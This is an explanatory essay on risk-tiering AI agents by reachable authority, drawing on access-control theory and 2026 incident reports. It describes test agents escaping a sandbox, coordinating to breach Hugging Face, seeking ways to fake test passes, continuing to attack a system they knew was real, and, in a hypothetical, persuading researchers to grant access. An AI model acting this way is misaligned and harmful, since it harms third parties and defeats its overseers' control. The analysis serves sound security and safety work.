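# Classifying AI agents by reachable authority, and whether every networked agent reaches everything

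## Permission, authority and reach

An AI agent is a software system in which a generative model, such as a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out, whereas a chatbot only produces text for a person to read. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, defines an agent as having at least one generative model and "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools for discretionary actions. The tools might be a web browser, a mail account, a database connection or a payment card.

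Organisations that deploy agents have begun to sort them into risk tiers, which determine how much scrutiny, restriction or approval each agent receives. Stanford's guide to classifying agents, *Know Your Risks*, bases its tiers on an agent's tools and actions, influence on decisions, external exposure and autonomy. Stanford requires a classification before deployment and an update when the agent's capabilities change. No common method exists yet. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) convened experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss risk tiers for advanced AI, and concluded that a complete standard would take further work.

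A scheme that sorts agents into tiers needs a description of what each agent can do. A narrow description lists what the agent is allowed to access. A wide one covers everything that could happen because of the agent, including what people and other programs do at its prompting. For example, an agent with no access to the payroll can still write to somebody who has it. The wide description is closer to what an assessor worries about, but it may be too wide to use if, as some argue, every agent with internet access can reach everything. Computer security researchers had worked out a vocabulary for both descriptions by 2006, well before anyone built agents on large language models.

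### Alice, Bob and the password file

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) distinguishes permission from authority. A permission is a right to act directly on a resource, as recorded by the system that guards it. Authority covers every effect a program can cause, either directly, by using its permissions, or indirectly, through its permitted interactions with other programs.

Miller and Shapiro give an example with two programs, Alice and Bob, and /etc/passwd, a Unix file that holds details of user accounts. Alice has permission to read the file, but Bob does not. Alice reads it and sends Bob copies of the text. This breaks no rule, and the system's records still list no right for Bob, but Bob now has the contents. Miller and Shapiro describe Alice as Bob's proxy and say that Bob has authority to read the file.

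Bob's authority depends on both permissions and behaviour. Alice must be permitted to read the file and to talk to Bob, and she must forward the text. If she never forwarded anything, Bob would lose this authority, though every recorded permission would stay the same. The permissions alone therefore don't determine Bob's authority.

Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), gives the same example for writing to a file. Bob is allowed to send requests to Alice, Alice is allowed to write to the file, and she writes whatever Bob asks. This version matters more for agents that might alter records.

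The distinction goes back to Bishop and Snyder's *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (1979), which distinguished *de jure* transfer, where a user acquires the direct right to read some information, from *de facto* transfer, where the user ends up with the information, usually as a copy. Miller defined permission and authority informally, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions for a small programming language.

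Recent writing on AI agents often uses "authority" in a different sense from Miller and Shapiro's. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) use it to mean the scope of resources a party may access and effects it may produce, and they focus on what users and policies have authorised. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates a declared "authority ceiling" from the set of actions an agent is technically capable of, given its model, tools, credentials and environment. That technical set is closer to Miller and Shapiro's sense, although it leaves out what others do in response to the agent's actions. Miller and Shapiro's sense suits questions about risk better, because an effect can do damage whether or not anyone approved it.

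### How much authority a task needs

Two Unix commands show how far apart permission, authority and need can drift. Both copy one file to another:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt`
- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

With `cp`, the shell (the program that interprets what a user types) passes two file names as strings of characters. `cp` has to find and open the files itself, and since the user might have typed any names, it must be able to open any file that the user can open. Miller and Shapiro conclude that even the least authority `cp` needs to work includes all of the user's authority over the file system.

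In the second command, the shell first opens both files and then passes `cat` an open connection to each, which is all `cat` needs. On an ordinary Unix machine, `cat` still runs with all the user's rights, but an operating system could remove the rights it doesn't need and the copy would still succeed.

The same choice arises with agents. An agent told to pay "the March invoice" and given a whole mailbox to search is like `cp`, while an agent given only that invoice is like `cat`. Operators can often reduce the authority an agent needs by changing how they give it the task.

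Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have no more privilege than its job requires. Miller and Shapiro point out that "privilege" could mean permission or authority, and that the difference is enormous. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, makes least privilege its first principle for agents. The hazard it addresses with this principle includes agents that gain capabilities through tools, calls to other services and delegation to other agents, which is a matter of authority. Its example practices, which are task-scoped tool permissions, runtime restrictions on capability and fresh authorisation for each action, mostly govern permissions. They also limit authority, but how much depends on everyone the agent can still communicate with.

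### The access graph and its closure

An access graph shows who can act on what. Its nodes are agents, people, programs and resources, and an edge, drawn as an arrow, runs from A to B when A can act on B or through B. Including people departs little from the original idea, because Miller and Shapiro in effect treat a human user, along with the user's shell and files, as another program.

The transitive closure of the graph records everything reachable by following arrows for any number of steps. For a single node A, the computation goes like this:

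1. Collect every node to which A has an arrow.
2. Add every node to which any collected node has an arrow.
3. Repeat the second step until a round adds nothing new.

The result is every node X that has a path A → … → X. The procedure always stops because the graph has finitely many nodes, and it takes little computation even on large graphs. Following the arrows forward correctly finds what an agent can change, since Bob's request passes through Alice to the file. Reading needs more care because the information travels against the arrows.

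Closures matter because of what they exclude. Miller and Shapiro put the rule as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Two parts of a graph with no path between them can never become connected, because no party exists who could introduce them. In their example, a buyer who does not trust a calculator's maker can still safely type in her finances if the calculator is in a box with no wires coming out.

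Real systems also let permissions be transferred. In the take-grant model, which Lipton and Snyder introduced in 1977, some rights allow their holder to pass other rights along, so the arrows in the permission graph change over time. The textbook *Access Control Systems* describes information flow in this model as a generalisation of transitive closure problems.

Current designs for controlling agents use related graphs. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) build one from users, agents and resources, in which each delegation along a chain must narrow the scope of the one before it. They want to prevent a failure that resembles what *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the transitive delegation problem, in which a helper agent given the subtask "summarize" also inherits the right to write. In both cases a right passes down the chain, and a system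 can restrict it at each step. An access graph that includes people also has arrows along which no right passes. When an agent's email leads an employee to alter a record, the employee uses their own permission, so narrowing the agent's credentials leaves that path open as long as the agent can send mail.

### Two bounds, and why the answer is "no" or "maybe"

In general, nobody can compute exactly what Bob will have authority to do, because it depends on how every party along every path will behave. Miller classes this exact set of effects as intractable. An analyst can instead compute a conservative bound, which is a larger set that includes every possible effect but may also include many that will not happen.

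A conservative bound can therefore give only two answers, "no" and "maybe". Suppose the question is whether Bob could ever alter the password file. If the alteration lies outside the bound, it also lies outside the smaller set of things Bob could actually do, so the answer is a reliable "no". If it lies inside the bound, the answer is "maybe", because the bound can also include things Bob could never do.

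Miller and Shapiro describe two such bounds on authority. The arrangement-only bound uses nothing but the current layout of permissions, and in effect treats every program as hostile, ready to do anything its permissions allow. The partially behavioural bound adds knowledge of how some of the parties behave, and so comes out smaller. In the notation of Miller's thesis, with EA for the authority a program will eventually have, BA for the behavioural bound and TA for the bound from the arrangement (or topology) alone,

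EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA.

Miller rates TA as easy to compute and both bounds as safe to rely on. A list of current permissions is trivial to check but unsafe, because it misses indirect access. He objects that TA is too large, so an organisation that uses it will reject many acceptable arrangements.

The caretaker, a small program based on a 1974 design by Redell, shows the gap between the two bounds. Alice wants to let Bob use a third program, Carol, for a limited time. She writes a forwarder, gives Bob access only to the forwarder, and keeps a switch that turns it off. The arrangement-only bound has to allow for the forwarder giving Bob direct access to Carol, which he would keep after Alice turned the forwarder off. Anyone who reads the forwarder's dozen or so lines of code can see that it never does this. The tighter bound uses that fact, and the assumption that Carol does not hand out direct access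 to herself, to rule out permanent access. A list of who has permission to access Carol errs in the opposite direction, because it omits Bob even while he is using her.

A finding that an agent cannot reach something is only as reliable as the graph it is based on. Miller and Shapiro set aside covert channels (leaks through timing and other side effects) and assume that the underlying system enforces its own rules. A software flaw that lets an agent bypass those rules is in effect an arrow missing from the graph. The tighter bound also depends on beliefs about behaviour, and a mistaken belief can remove a path that really exists. The analyst can check a belief about a short program by reading its code, but cannot check a belief about a person that way.

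### Four agents and one clerk

The following example uses an invented company and invented figures. The protected outcome, meaning the specified event under assessment, is a change to a supplier's bank details in the company's accounts. Anyone who can change those details can redirect the next payment. A clerk can make the change alone.

The company runs four agents. The Summariser reads one folder and has no network connection, and the clerk reads its summaries. The Bookkeeper may write to the accounts and exchange data with one supplier through that supplier's software interface. The Researcher may browse the open web and submit forms. The Assistant has access to the web, email and a payment card with a $200 limit. The Researcher and the Assistant are networked agents, meaning they can exchange data with systems or people on the open internet.

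| From | To | What the edge allows | Chance of success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Supplier's bank details | Change them, alone | – | – |
| Summariser | Folder | Read | – | – |
| Summariser | Clerk | Supply summaries that the clerk reads | No figure | No figure |
| Bookkeeper | Accounts, including the bank details | Write | – | – |
| Bookkeeper | One supplier's interface | Call | – | – |
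| Researcher | Open web | Browse, submit forms | – | – |
| Researcher | Clerk | Persuade, through a contact form | 0.01 per attempt | $2 per attempt |
| Assistant | Open web | Browse | – | – |
| Assistant | Clerk | Persuade, by email | 0.05 per attempt | $2 per attempt |
| Assistant | Contractor | Hire | 0.8 | $150 |
| Contractor | Clerk | Persuade | 0.1 | Within the $150 |

Persuading the clerk means getting the clerk to change the bank details. The Assistant can email the clerk itself or try to hire a contractor to approach the clerk. The contractor's 0.1 applies only once the hire has gone through. The Bookkeeper can change the bank details itself, because they are in the accounts it has permission to write to. The Summariser has no network access, but it is not fully isolated, because its output goes to the one person who can make the change.

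The first three columns give the arrangement, which is all that the arrangement-only bound uses. The chances of success are knowledge about behaviour, but of a weaker kind than the caretaker's code provides. Reading that code shows that something never happens, so the analyst can remove the path. The clerk does comply with one email in twenty, so the arrow from the Assistant to the clerk stays in both bounds. The Researcher's arrow also stays in both, because one attempt in a hundred succeeds.

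## The argument that every networked agent can reach everything

The case for classifying agents by reach is that a list of permissions can leave out some of what an agent can bring about. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) notes that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the right to approve someone else's access. An agent may also influence other agents, so that their combined permissions allow something none of them could do alone. A reviewer who checks permissions one at a time can find each one harmless and miss the combination. Parisel therefore includes in an agent's "effective autonomy" the actions of every agent it can reach through chains of influence.

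A similar idea appeared earlier in work on AI auditing. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, use the term "affordances" for the resources and opportunities that a system's environment gives it for affecting the world, such as internet access. They then define three sets of behaviours:

- Absolute capabilities are what the system could do given any affordances at all.
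- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities are what it could do with its present affordances plus any others it could eventually obtain from where it is.

They illustrate reachable capabilities with a language model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web and find a calculator there. In a more worrying example, a dangerous system's only contact with the world is a terminal through which it talks to researchers. If the system is able enough, Sharkey and colleagues argue, it may manipulate the researchers into giving it internet access, so its reachable capabilities may be very large even though its contextual capabilities are small. They recommend auditing any decision that expands a system's affordances, with more auditing as either affordances or absolute capabilities grow.

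In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) build on this framework. They separate affordances from permissions, and advise developers to plan for the possibility that future systems will manipulate poorly informed users into granting more of either.

Sharkey and colleagues define reachable capabilities as things the system itself could do. Authority is a similar notion, but it also covers what other people do because of the system. Both involve following chains, and the word "eventually" in the definition sets no limit on how long a chain may be or how many resources it may use.

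### The objection in five steps

That lack of a limit gives rise to an objection:

1. A sound classification counts every effect an agent could possibly have, including effects that pass through other programs and other people.
2. Internet access connects an agent to people, to services that work for payment and to systems with security flaws.
3. From these, further chains lead to almost any resource.
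4. All networked agents therefore have nearly the same transitive closure.
5. A label that all networked agents share cannot rank them by risk.

The objection is to sorting agents by reach, and it is compatible with any view of how dangerous they are. An assessor who accepted all five steps would still know that networked agents could do a great deal of harm, but would have no reason to put a web research agent in a lower tier than an agent with a payment card.

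### Counting every possible effect

An assessor has good reason to count every possible effect. If the analysis omits one, it can no longer reliably rule effects out, and a conservative bound provides no other firm conclusions. But an effect that the permissions allow may still be impossible, because some program on the path will never perform the required step.

Miller and Shapiro complain that the formal security literature overlooked this for thirty years. In a capability system, a program may use an object only if it holds a reference to it. Researchers treated every program as hostile, as the arrangement-only bound does, and claimed to prove that capability systems could not enforce some basic policies, including revocation, which means taking back access after giving it. The caretaker does enforce revocation, but the researchers missed it because their proofs did not allow for a program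 that reliably refuses a request.

The same mistake is possible on a smaller scale, with a web page that carries an untrusted advertisement. In an example from Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens, in *Reasoning about Object Capabilities with Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity*, the page gives the advertisement a wrapper around one part of the page. The wrapper passes on requests to edit that part, but returns an error when the advertisement tries to move up to the rest of the page. The access graph has a path from the advertisement through the wrapper to the whole page, so a bound based on the graph's shape can't rule out that the advertisement reaches all of it. The paper's proof method takes the wrapper's behaviour into account, and can show that the advertisement stays within its own part of the page.

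The first step of the objection is therefore too strong. A sound classification must count every effect that the analyst cannot rule out, and knowledge of behaviour can rule some out. It can rule out many effects on paths that run through short programs, but far fewer on paths that run through people, which matter most for networked agents.

*AuthorityLens* (2026) narrows the demand in another way, by measuring authority against a finite set of outcomes declared in advance. This makes the assessment manageable but does not prevent saturation, since every networked agent might still reach every outcome in the set.

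### What Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved

A defender of the objection could reply that analysts have to assume the worst, because exact reach is impossible to compute. The classic result on this is in *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976), which models a protection system as a table of who holds which rights over what, together with commands that change the table. A starting table is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands could enter that right in a cell that did not contain it before. The paper proves that whether a table is unsafe is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every table and every set of commands.

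The proof builds a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a party in the table. The symbol in the cell becomes a right that the party holds over itself, and another right marks the machine's current state and position. Each move of the machine becomes a command. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine enters its final state, and no algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it will reach that state.

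Harrison and colleagues stress that the theorem does not rule out deciding safety for a particular system, or even for whole classes of systems. They give an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation, although they consider such systems too restricted to be realistic. If no command can create new parties or files, safety is decidable but PSPACE-complete, so the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the table. Miller and Shapiro note that people often misread the paper as saying that safety is never decidable, and they cite three protection systems for which researchers had shown it to be decidable.

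Undecidability rules out a general method for determining exactly what an agent can reach. A conservative bound does not need such a method, so the answer does not have to be "everything".

The 1976 paper also contains an early, small case of the saturation problem. Suppose the owner of a file wants to know whether giving a colleague access could lead to a leak. The owner can give anyone access, so a test that includes the owner will always return "unsafe". Harrison and colleagues advise deleting the owner from the table before running the test, and perhaps also other "reliable" parties whom the owner trusts not to pass access on. Even in this much simpler setting, the worst-case test was useful only after somebody had decided whom to trust.

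### From connection to reach

Internet access connects an agent to people, paid services and flawed systems, and there are documented cases of agents using such connections to extend their reach. But "internet access" covers very different arrangements. Of the company's four agents, the Researcher can browse and submit forms, while the Assistant can also send email and spend $200. The objection depends on the assumption that any access lets an agent reach everything, which would make these differences unimportant.

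The best theoretical support for that assumption comes from the take-grant model. Its parties are either subjects, which can act, or objects such as files, which cannot. If an arrow labelled *t* (take) runs from a subject to another party, the subject can copy any right that party holds. If the arrow is labelled *g* (grant), the subject can give that party any right the subject holds. Subjects can also create new parties and delete rights.

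Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, restates the theorem on when a right can be shared. In a graph that contains only subjects, a subject *p* can acquire a given right over *q* if and only if:

- some subject *s* already holds that right over *q*, and
- a path of arrows labelled *t* or *g* joins *p* to *s*, whichever way the arrows point.

It may seem odd that the direction of the arrows makes no difference. Suppose Dana has only a grant arrow to Erik, so she can give him rights but take none from him, and Erik holds a right over *q*. Dana can get that right as follows:

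1. Dana creates a new object, a drop box, with take and grant rights over it.
2. She gives Erik the grant right over the drop box.
3. Erik puts his right over *q* into the drop box.
4. Dana takes it out.

If *t* and *g* arrows join all the subjects into one connected network, each subject can therefore acquire any right over another party that any of them holds. They all have the same potential reach, as the objection predicts. Parisel similarly models any channel between two AI agents as running both ways, because an agent that delegates a task may be influenced by what comes back.

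The theorem depends on two assumptions that don't fit the internet well. The first is that every party can act. Once the graph includes passive objects, direction matters again. If Dana and Erik can each put rights into the same file but neither can take any out, nothing passes between them by that route, because the file cannot act. The second is that every party is willing to help. The theorem "presumes perfect cooperation", in Snyder's words, but the third step in the example happens only if Erik is willing. To relax this assumption, Snyder defines a second test, for theft, in which nobody who holds the right at the start ever grants it. Theft is still possible in many graphs, for example where others can help the thief acquire a take right over a holder. Snyder also calculates the minimum number of parties who must act, which separates cases that the sharing theorem treats alike.

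An email address is a much weaker connection than a take or grant arrow. The Assistant can ask the clerk to change a supplier's bank details, but it cannot take the clerk's right to do so, and the clerk complies with one such email in twenty. The theorem proves that the outcome is possible if everyone helps, but it does not cover how often strangers help.

### Heat-ray

The most useful study of a real network is *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009), which examines "identity snowball attacks" on a large organisation's computers. An attacker who takes over one machine can act as any user logged in there. If one of those users has administrative privileges on other machines, the attacker can take those over too, then use the accounts logged in on them, and so on.

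Dunagan and colleagues built a graph from 8.5 days of records from March 2007. It covered 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups, which are sets of accounts that share privileges. Its roughly 4.5 million arrows showed who had logged in where, who belonged to which group, and which accounts and groups had administrative privileges on which machines. They then picked 1,000 machines at random from those with at least one login and calculated how far an attacker could spread from each, without carrying out an attack.

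From 981 of the 1,000 machines, an attacker could reach more than 1,000 others. That count ignored when people logged in. In a separate test on 100 starting machines, an attacker could use an account only at the moment of login, and the median attacker still reached more than 1,000 machines within four days.

The counts stop at 1,000 machines, about half a percent of the network, because the researchers withheld larger numbers for confidentiality. The study therefore shows that nearly every starting point could reach many machines, but it doesn't show whether any could reach the whole network or whether they all reached the same machines.

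Heat-ray is a program that proposes changes to the configuration, such as removing a group's privileges or restricting where a powerful account may log in. It looks for small sets of arrows whose removal would split the graph, and it learns from which proposals a reviewer accepts. The researchers ran ten rounds and accepted 1,745 of 9,000 proposals, using guidelines they had developed with the organisation's administrators about which changes would still let people do their jobs. After each round, they drew a fresh sample of 1,000 machines and used the graph to calculate how many could reach more than 1,000 others. That number fell to 453 after the first round and 41 after the tenth.

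| Stage | Starting machines, of 1,000 sampled, that could reach more than 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| Original configuration | 981 |
| After one round of changes | 453 |
| After ten rounds | 41 |

The choice of which arrows to remove affected how much reach remained. A combination of simpler rules stripped privileges from groups with many members and many machines, and limited where powerful accounts logged in. It left more than 240 starting machines with large reach. The researchers allowed the combination 6,000 proposals and Heat-ray 9,000, which may explain part of the difference.

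Heat-ray partly supports the objection. Locally reasonable decisions to grant access added up to a network in which an attacker could get far from almost any foothold. But this near-universal reach came from the configuration, and the organisation could have removed most of it without stopping people's work. Reach across the internet is less reliable than reach within that network, but harder to remove. An arrow in Heat-ray's graph stands for near-certain control, so a chain of five arrows is nearly as reliable as one, while a chain of five requests to strangers is much less reliable than a single request. One organisation also administered every machine in the study, whereas a company that deploys an agent can cut the agent's own connections but not those between strangers further along the chain.

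### Whether the closures coincide

Suppose the people, services and systems on the internet form one large group in which everyone can reach everyone else. Any agent with an arrow to one member of the group then has the whole group in its closure, along with everything the group can reach. Two such agents can differ only in resources that one of them can reach and the group cannot. There will be few of these, because most resources have users, and the group can reach most users by email. Even the Bookkeeper, which is not a networked agent and exchanges data with only one supplier, reaches the group through that supplier's staff.

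On that assumption the closures do nearly coincide, partly because a closure ignores obstacles that agents would meet along the way. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, a framework published in 2026, points out that ordinary reachability cannot represent joint requirements. If a payment needs two managers' approval, the graph has an arrow from each manager to the payment, so an agent that can influence only one manager appears to reach the payment.

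A closure also ignores differences in ability. Two agents with identical connections may have very different reachable capabilities, in Sharkey and colleagues' sense, if one runs on a much weaker model. But this difference is hard to use in a conservative bound because, as Sharkey and colleagues warn, tests of behaviour cannot conclusively show that a system is unable to do something. An assessor who insists on a reliable "no" therefore cannot remove an arrow just because the agent failed to use it in testing.

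The closest formal parallel to the collapse is in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), which analyses agents whose permissions can grow while they work. The user sets a ceiling, and the agent gains permissions below it as evidence accumulates that it should have them. If the agent can produce that evidence itself, for example by passing tests in its own session, the only guaranteed limit is the ceiling. The evidence rules may still make the agent more reliable, but they do not tighten the worst case. A tighter guarantee requires at least one condition that the agent cannot meet using the authority it already has. The paper's examples include an independently controlled evaluator and a fresh approval from a person.

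Much of the dispute about networked agents is over whether an agent can bring about a person's approval. If an analyst assumes it cannot, each approval is a barrier and closures stay small. If the agent might persuade the approver, the approval is another gate it may be able to open, and closures grow until they differ little from one another. A worst-case analysis that includes persuasion has to assume that the agent might succeed.

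Parisel instead avoids saturation by including only an enterprise's own agents in the graph and drawing an arrow between two agents only when the influence between them scores above a threshold that the enterprise sets. The score reflects how sensitive the agents' resources are and how far apart they lie in the organisation, so the threshold removes influence that would matter little if it worked. Influence that is unlikely to work fills a networked agent's closure, and the threshold does not remove this influence.

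### How much a shared label tells the assessor

The loss from a shared label can be measured in bits. Take the company's four agents and the protected outcome, a change to a supplier's bank details. Somebody picks one of the four at random and tells the assessor only its label. If a share *p* of the agents has a given label, the average information the assessor receives is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

summed over the labels in use. If all four agents had different labels, H would be log₂ 4 = 2 bits, enough to identify the agent every time.

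The closure gives each agent either "no" or "maybe". The Summariser's result depends on whether the graph includes an arrow for the clerk reading its summaries.

| Agent | Label without the Summariser's arrow to the clerk | Label with it |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser | No | Maybe |
| Bookkeeper | Maybe | Maybe |
| Researcher | Maybe | Maybe |
| Assistant | Maybe | Maybe |
| Information | 0.81 bits | 0 bits |

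Without the arrow, one agent in four has the label "no" and three have "maybe", so H = ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.415 ≈ 0.81 bits, which is close to the 1-bit maximum for a label with two values. All of this information comes from separating the Summariser from the other three agents. The label does not distinguish among those three, although the Bookkeeper can change the bank details in one step and the Researcher succeeds once in a hundred attempts. The figure also falls as networked agents become more common. In a company with 99 networked agents and one isolated agent, the label provides about 0.08 of the 6.64 bits needed to tell all 100 apart.

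The arrow belongs in the graph under the definition of authority, because the Summariser could write a summary that leads the clerk to change the details. With the arrow included, every agent is a "maybe", so applying the worst case consistently means the label no longer distinguishes even networked agents from the rest.

The number of bits a label carries measures how finely it distinguishes the agents, not how much each distinction matters, so even a label with the full 2 bits could rank them in the wrong order. But a label with no bits cannot rank them at all, so the last step of the objection holds wherever the closures coincide.

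### The answer that survives

Saturation does not make a "no" less reliable. If a complete graph has no path from an agent to an outcome, the agent cannot reach that outcome, however capable or hostile it is. No test of the agent's behaviour can provide the same assurance. For the most serious outcomes, an organisation might reasonably accept severe restrictions to get that assurance.

The restrictions usually have to be on the agent's side, because any resource in use has at least one arrow leading to it, from its user, and that person probably reads messages from others. Removing the agent's network connection helps but is not enough. Like the Summariser, the dangerous system in Sharkey and colleagues' example had no network connection, but it could still reach the outside world through the researchers at its terminal. The Summariser could do the same through the clerk.

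The company could make the answer "no" again by limiting what the Summariser can send. If a short program passed on only the number of overdue invoices, the clerk would no longer receive summaries, but the number could not contain a request. An analyst could confirm this by reading the program, as with the caretaker.

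## What internet access, persuasion and payment have given agents in practice

Two steps of the objection are factual claims. One is that internet access connects an agent to people, paid services and flawed systems. The other is that an agent can start from these and reach almost any resource through a chain of further steps. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents under test had acted on real people or organisations outside the test. We can check both claims against these disclosures and a large experiment on persuasion.

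This evidence can show that a path existed, that an agent took it during a test, or that an agent took it in ordinary use without being asked to. A conservative bound requires only that a path exists, so one case is enough to keep an arrow in the graph. A risk tier should also depend on how readily an agent will use the path in its assigned job. Tests are an uncertain guide to this because testers often switch off safeguards and set tasks that reward breaking in.

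### From a package store to Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the internet and from the other agents. The agent could run programs and install software from a package store inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI ran this store so that agents would not have to contact public software registries, according to its technical report on the incident (2026).

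All the agents shared the store, so they could leave messages for one another there. On 5 July, OpenAI took it offline after finding that somebody had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI then blocked the route that agents had used and resumed testing on 7 July. From 8 July, some agents used a previously unknown flaw in the store to reach the internet. An access graph of the intended set-up would have wrongly shown that they could not do this, because it would have had no arrow for the flaw.

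For METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the messages and about 1,300 transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Because there was so much material, the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents made mistakes, so the finer details are less certain than the overall picture.

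Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as set. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of 30–40% of its targets. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fake a pass and searched Hugging Face for clues about how OpenAI scored the test. They expected a scorer to read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI was not using one.

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Over the next three days, agents combined such credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own code on 41 production workers (components that process users' datasets), gained administrator access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the agents went from the first worker to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The Heat-ray study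 had calculated this kind of spread from login records.

Some obstacles did stop agents. Agents tried to open Hugging Face accounts, but OpenAI has not observed any succeeding. A few got approval to see restricted datasets, while other requests went unanswered, and Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots. But agents that already had real users' credentials could continue without their own accounts.

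Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably ended them, but could not establish which one. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. The company caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI was slower to respond. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's responders followed an alert to agents that were using the package store as a message board and a route into the network, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. This set off an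 alert that led OpenAI, the next day, to link its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own security tests for agents that had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

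The prompts said that the agents were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other. The agents could therefore reach the internet without having to escape from anything.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It broke in, took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop.

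An unreleased research model also failed to reach its assigned target. It scanned roughly 9,000 other targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. It ended the attack on its own after identifying the machine it had entered as unrelated to the exercise.

In the remaining incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One of them belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to the agent, which used them to get further into its systems.

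Anthropic points out that the agent did not know this company existed when it published the package. No list of the agent's tools or intended targets would have included the company. The agent could reach it because the company's scanner ran whatever appeared in the registry. This is authority in Miller and Shapiro's sense, since the effect depended on how another program behaved.

The agents in these incidents used basic methods and exploited no complex flaws. This supports the claim that the internet connects agents to systems they can break into. It is weaker evidence that they can break into well-defended systems, because an agent that can scan thousands of targets needs only one with a weak password. One break-in among 9,000 scanned targets also doesn't give a success rate, because an agent can scan a system without trying to enter it.

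### Persuasion under controlled conditions

The objection that every networked agent reaches everything depends most on what agents can reach through people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI systems with that of skilled humans in four preregistered experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

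In the experiments on attitudes, participants first rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a randomly assigned persuader, without being told whether it was an AI or a human. Afterwards they rated their agreement again. The effect is the change in their agreement compared with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

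The elite debaters on the human side, who included four world champions, had considerable help. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a later experiment, 43 of them had about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

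| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the individual estimates for the laypeople and debaters exceeded the AI's average. The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims.

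In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations on policy, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading would matter for a chain that needs somebody's help over several months, but it offers little protection against a single act. The clerk in the invented company needs to stay persuaded only long enough to change a supplier's bank details.

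There are better reasons to doubt that these numbers apply to the clerk. The participants had volunteered for paid conversations and could lose no more than a pound by agreeing. The clerk's job includes refusing improper requests, and the clerk may not read a long message from a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly warn that persuasive skill "does not imply limitless reach", because an AI still has to get through to the people it is supposed to persuade.

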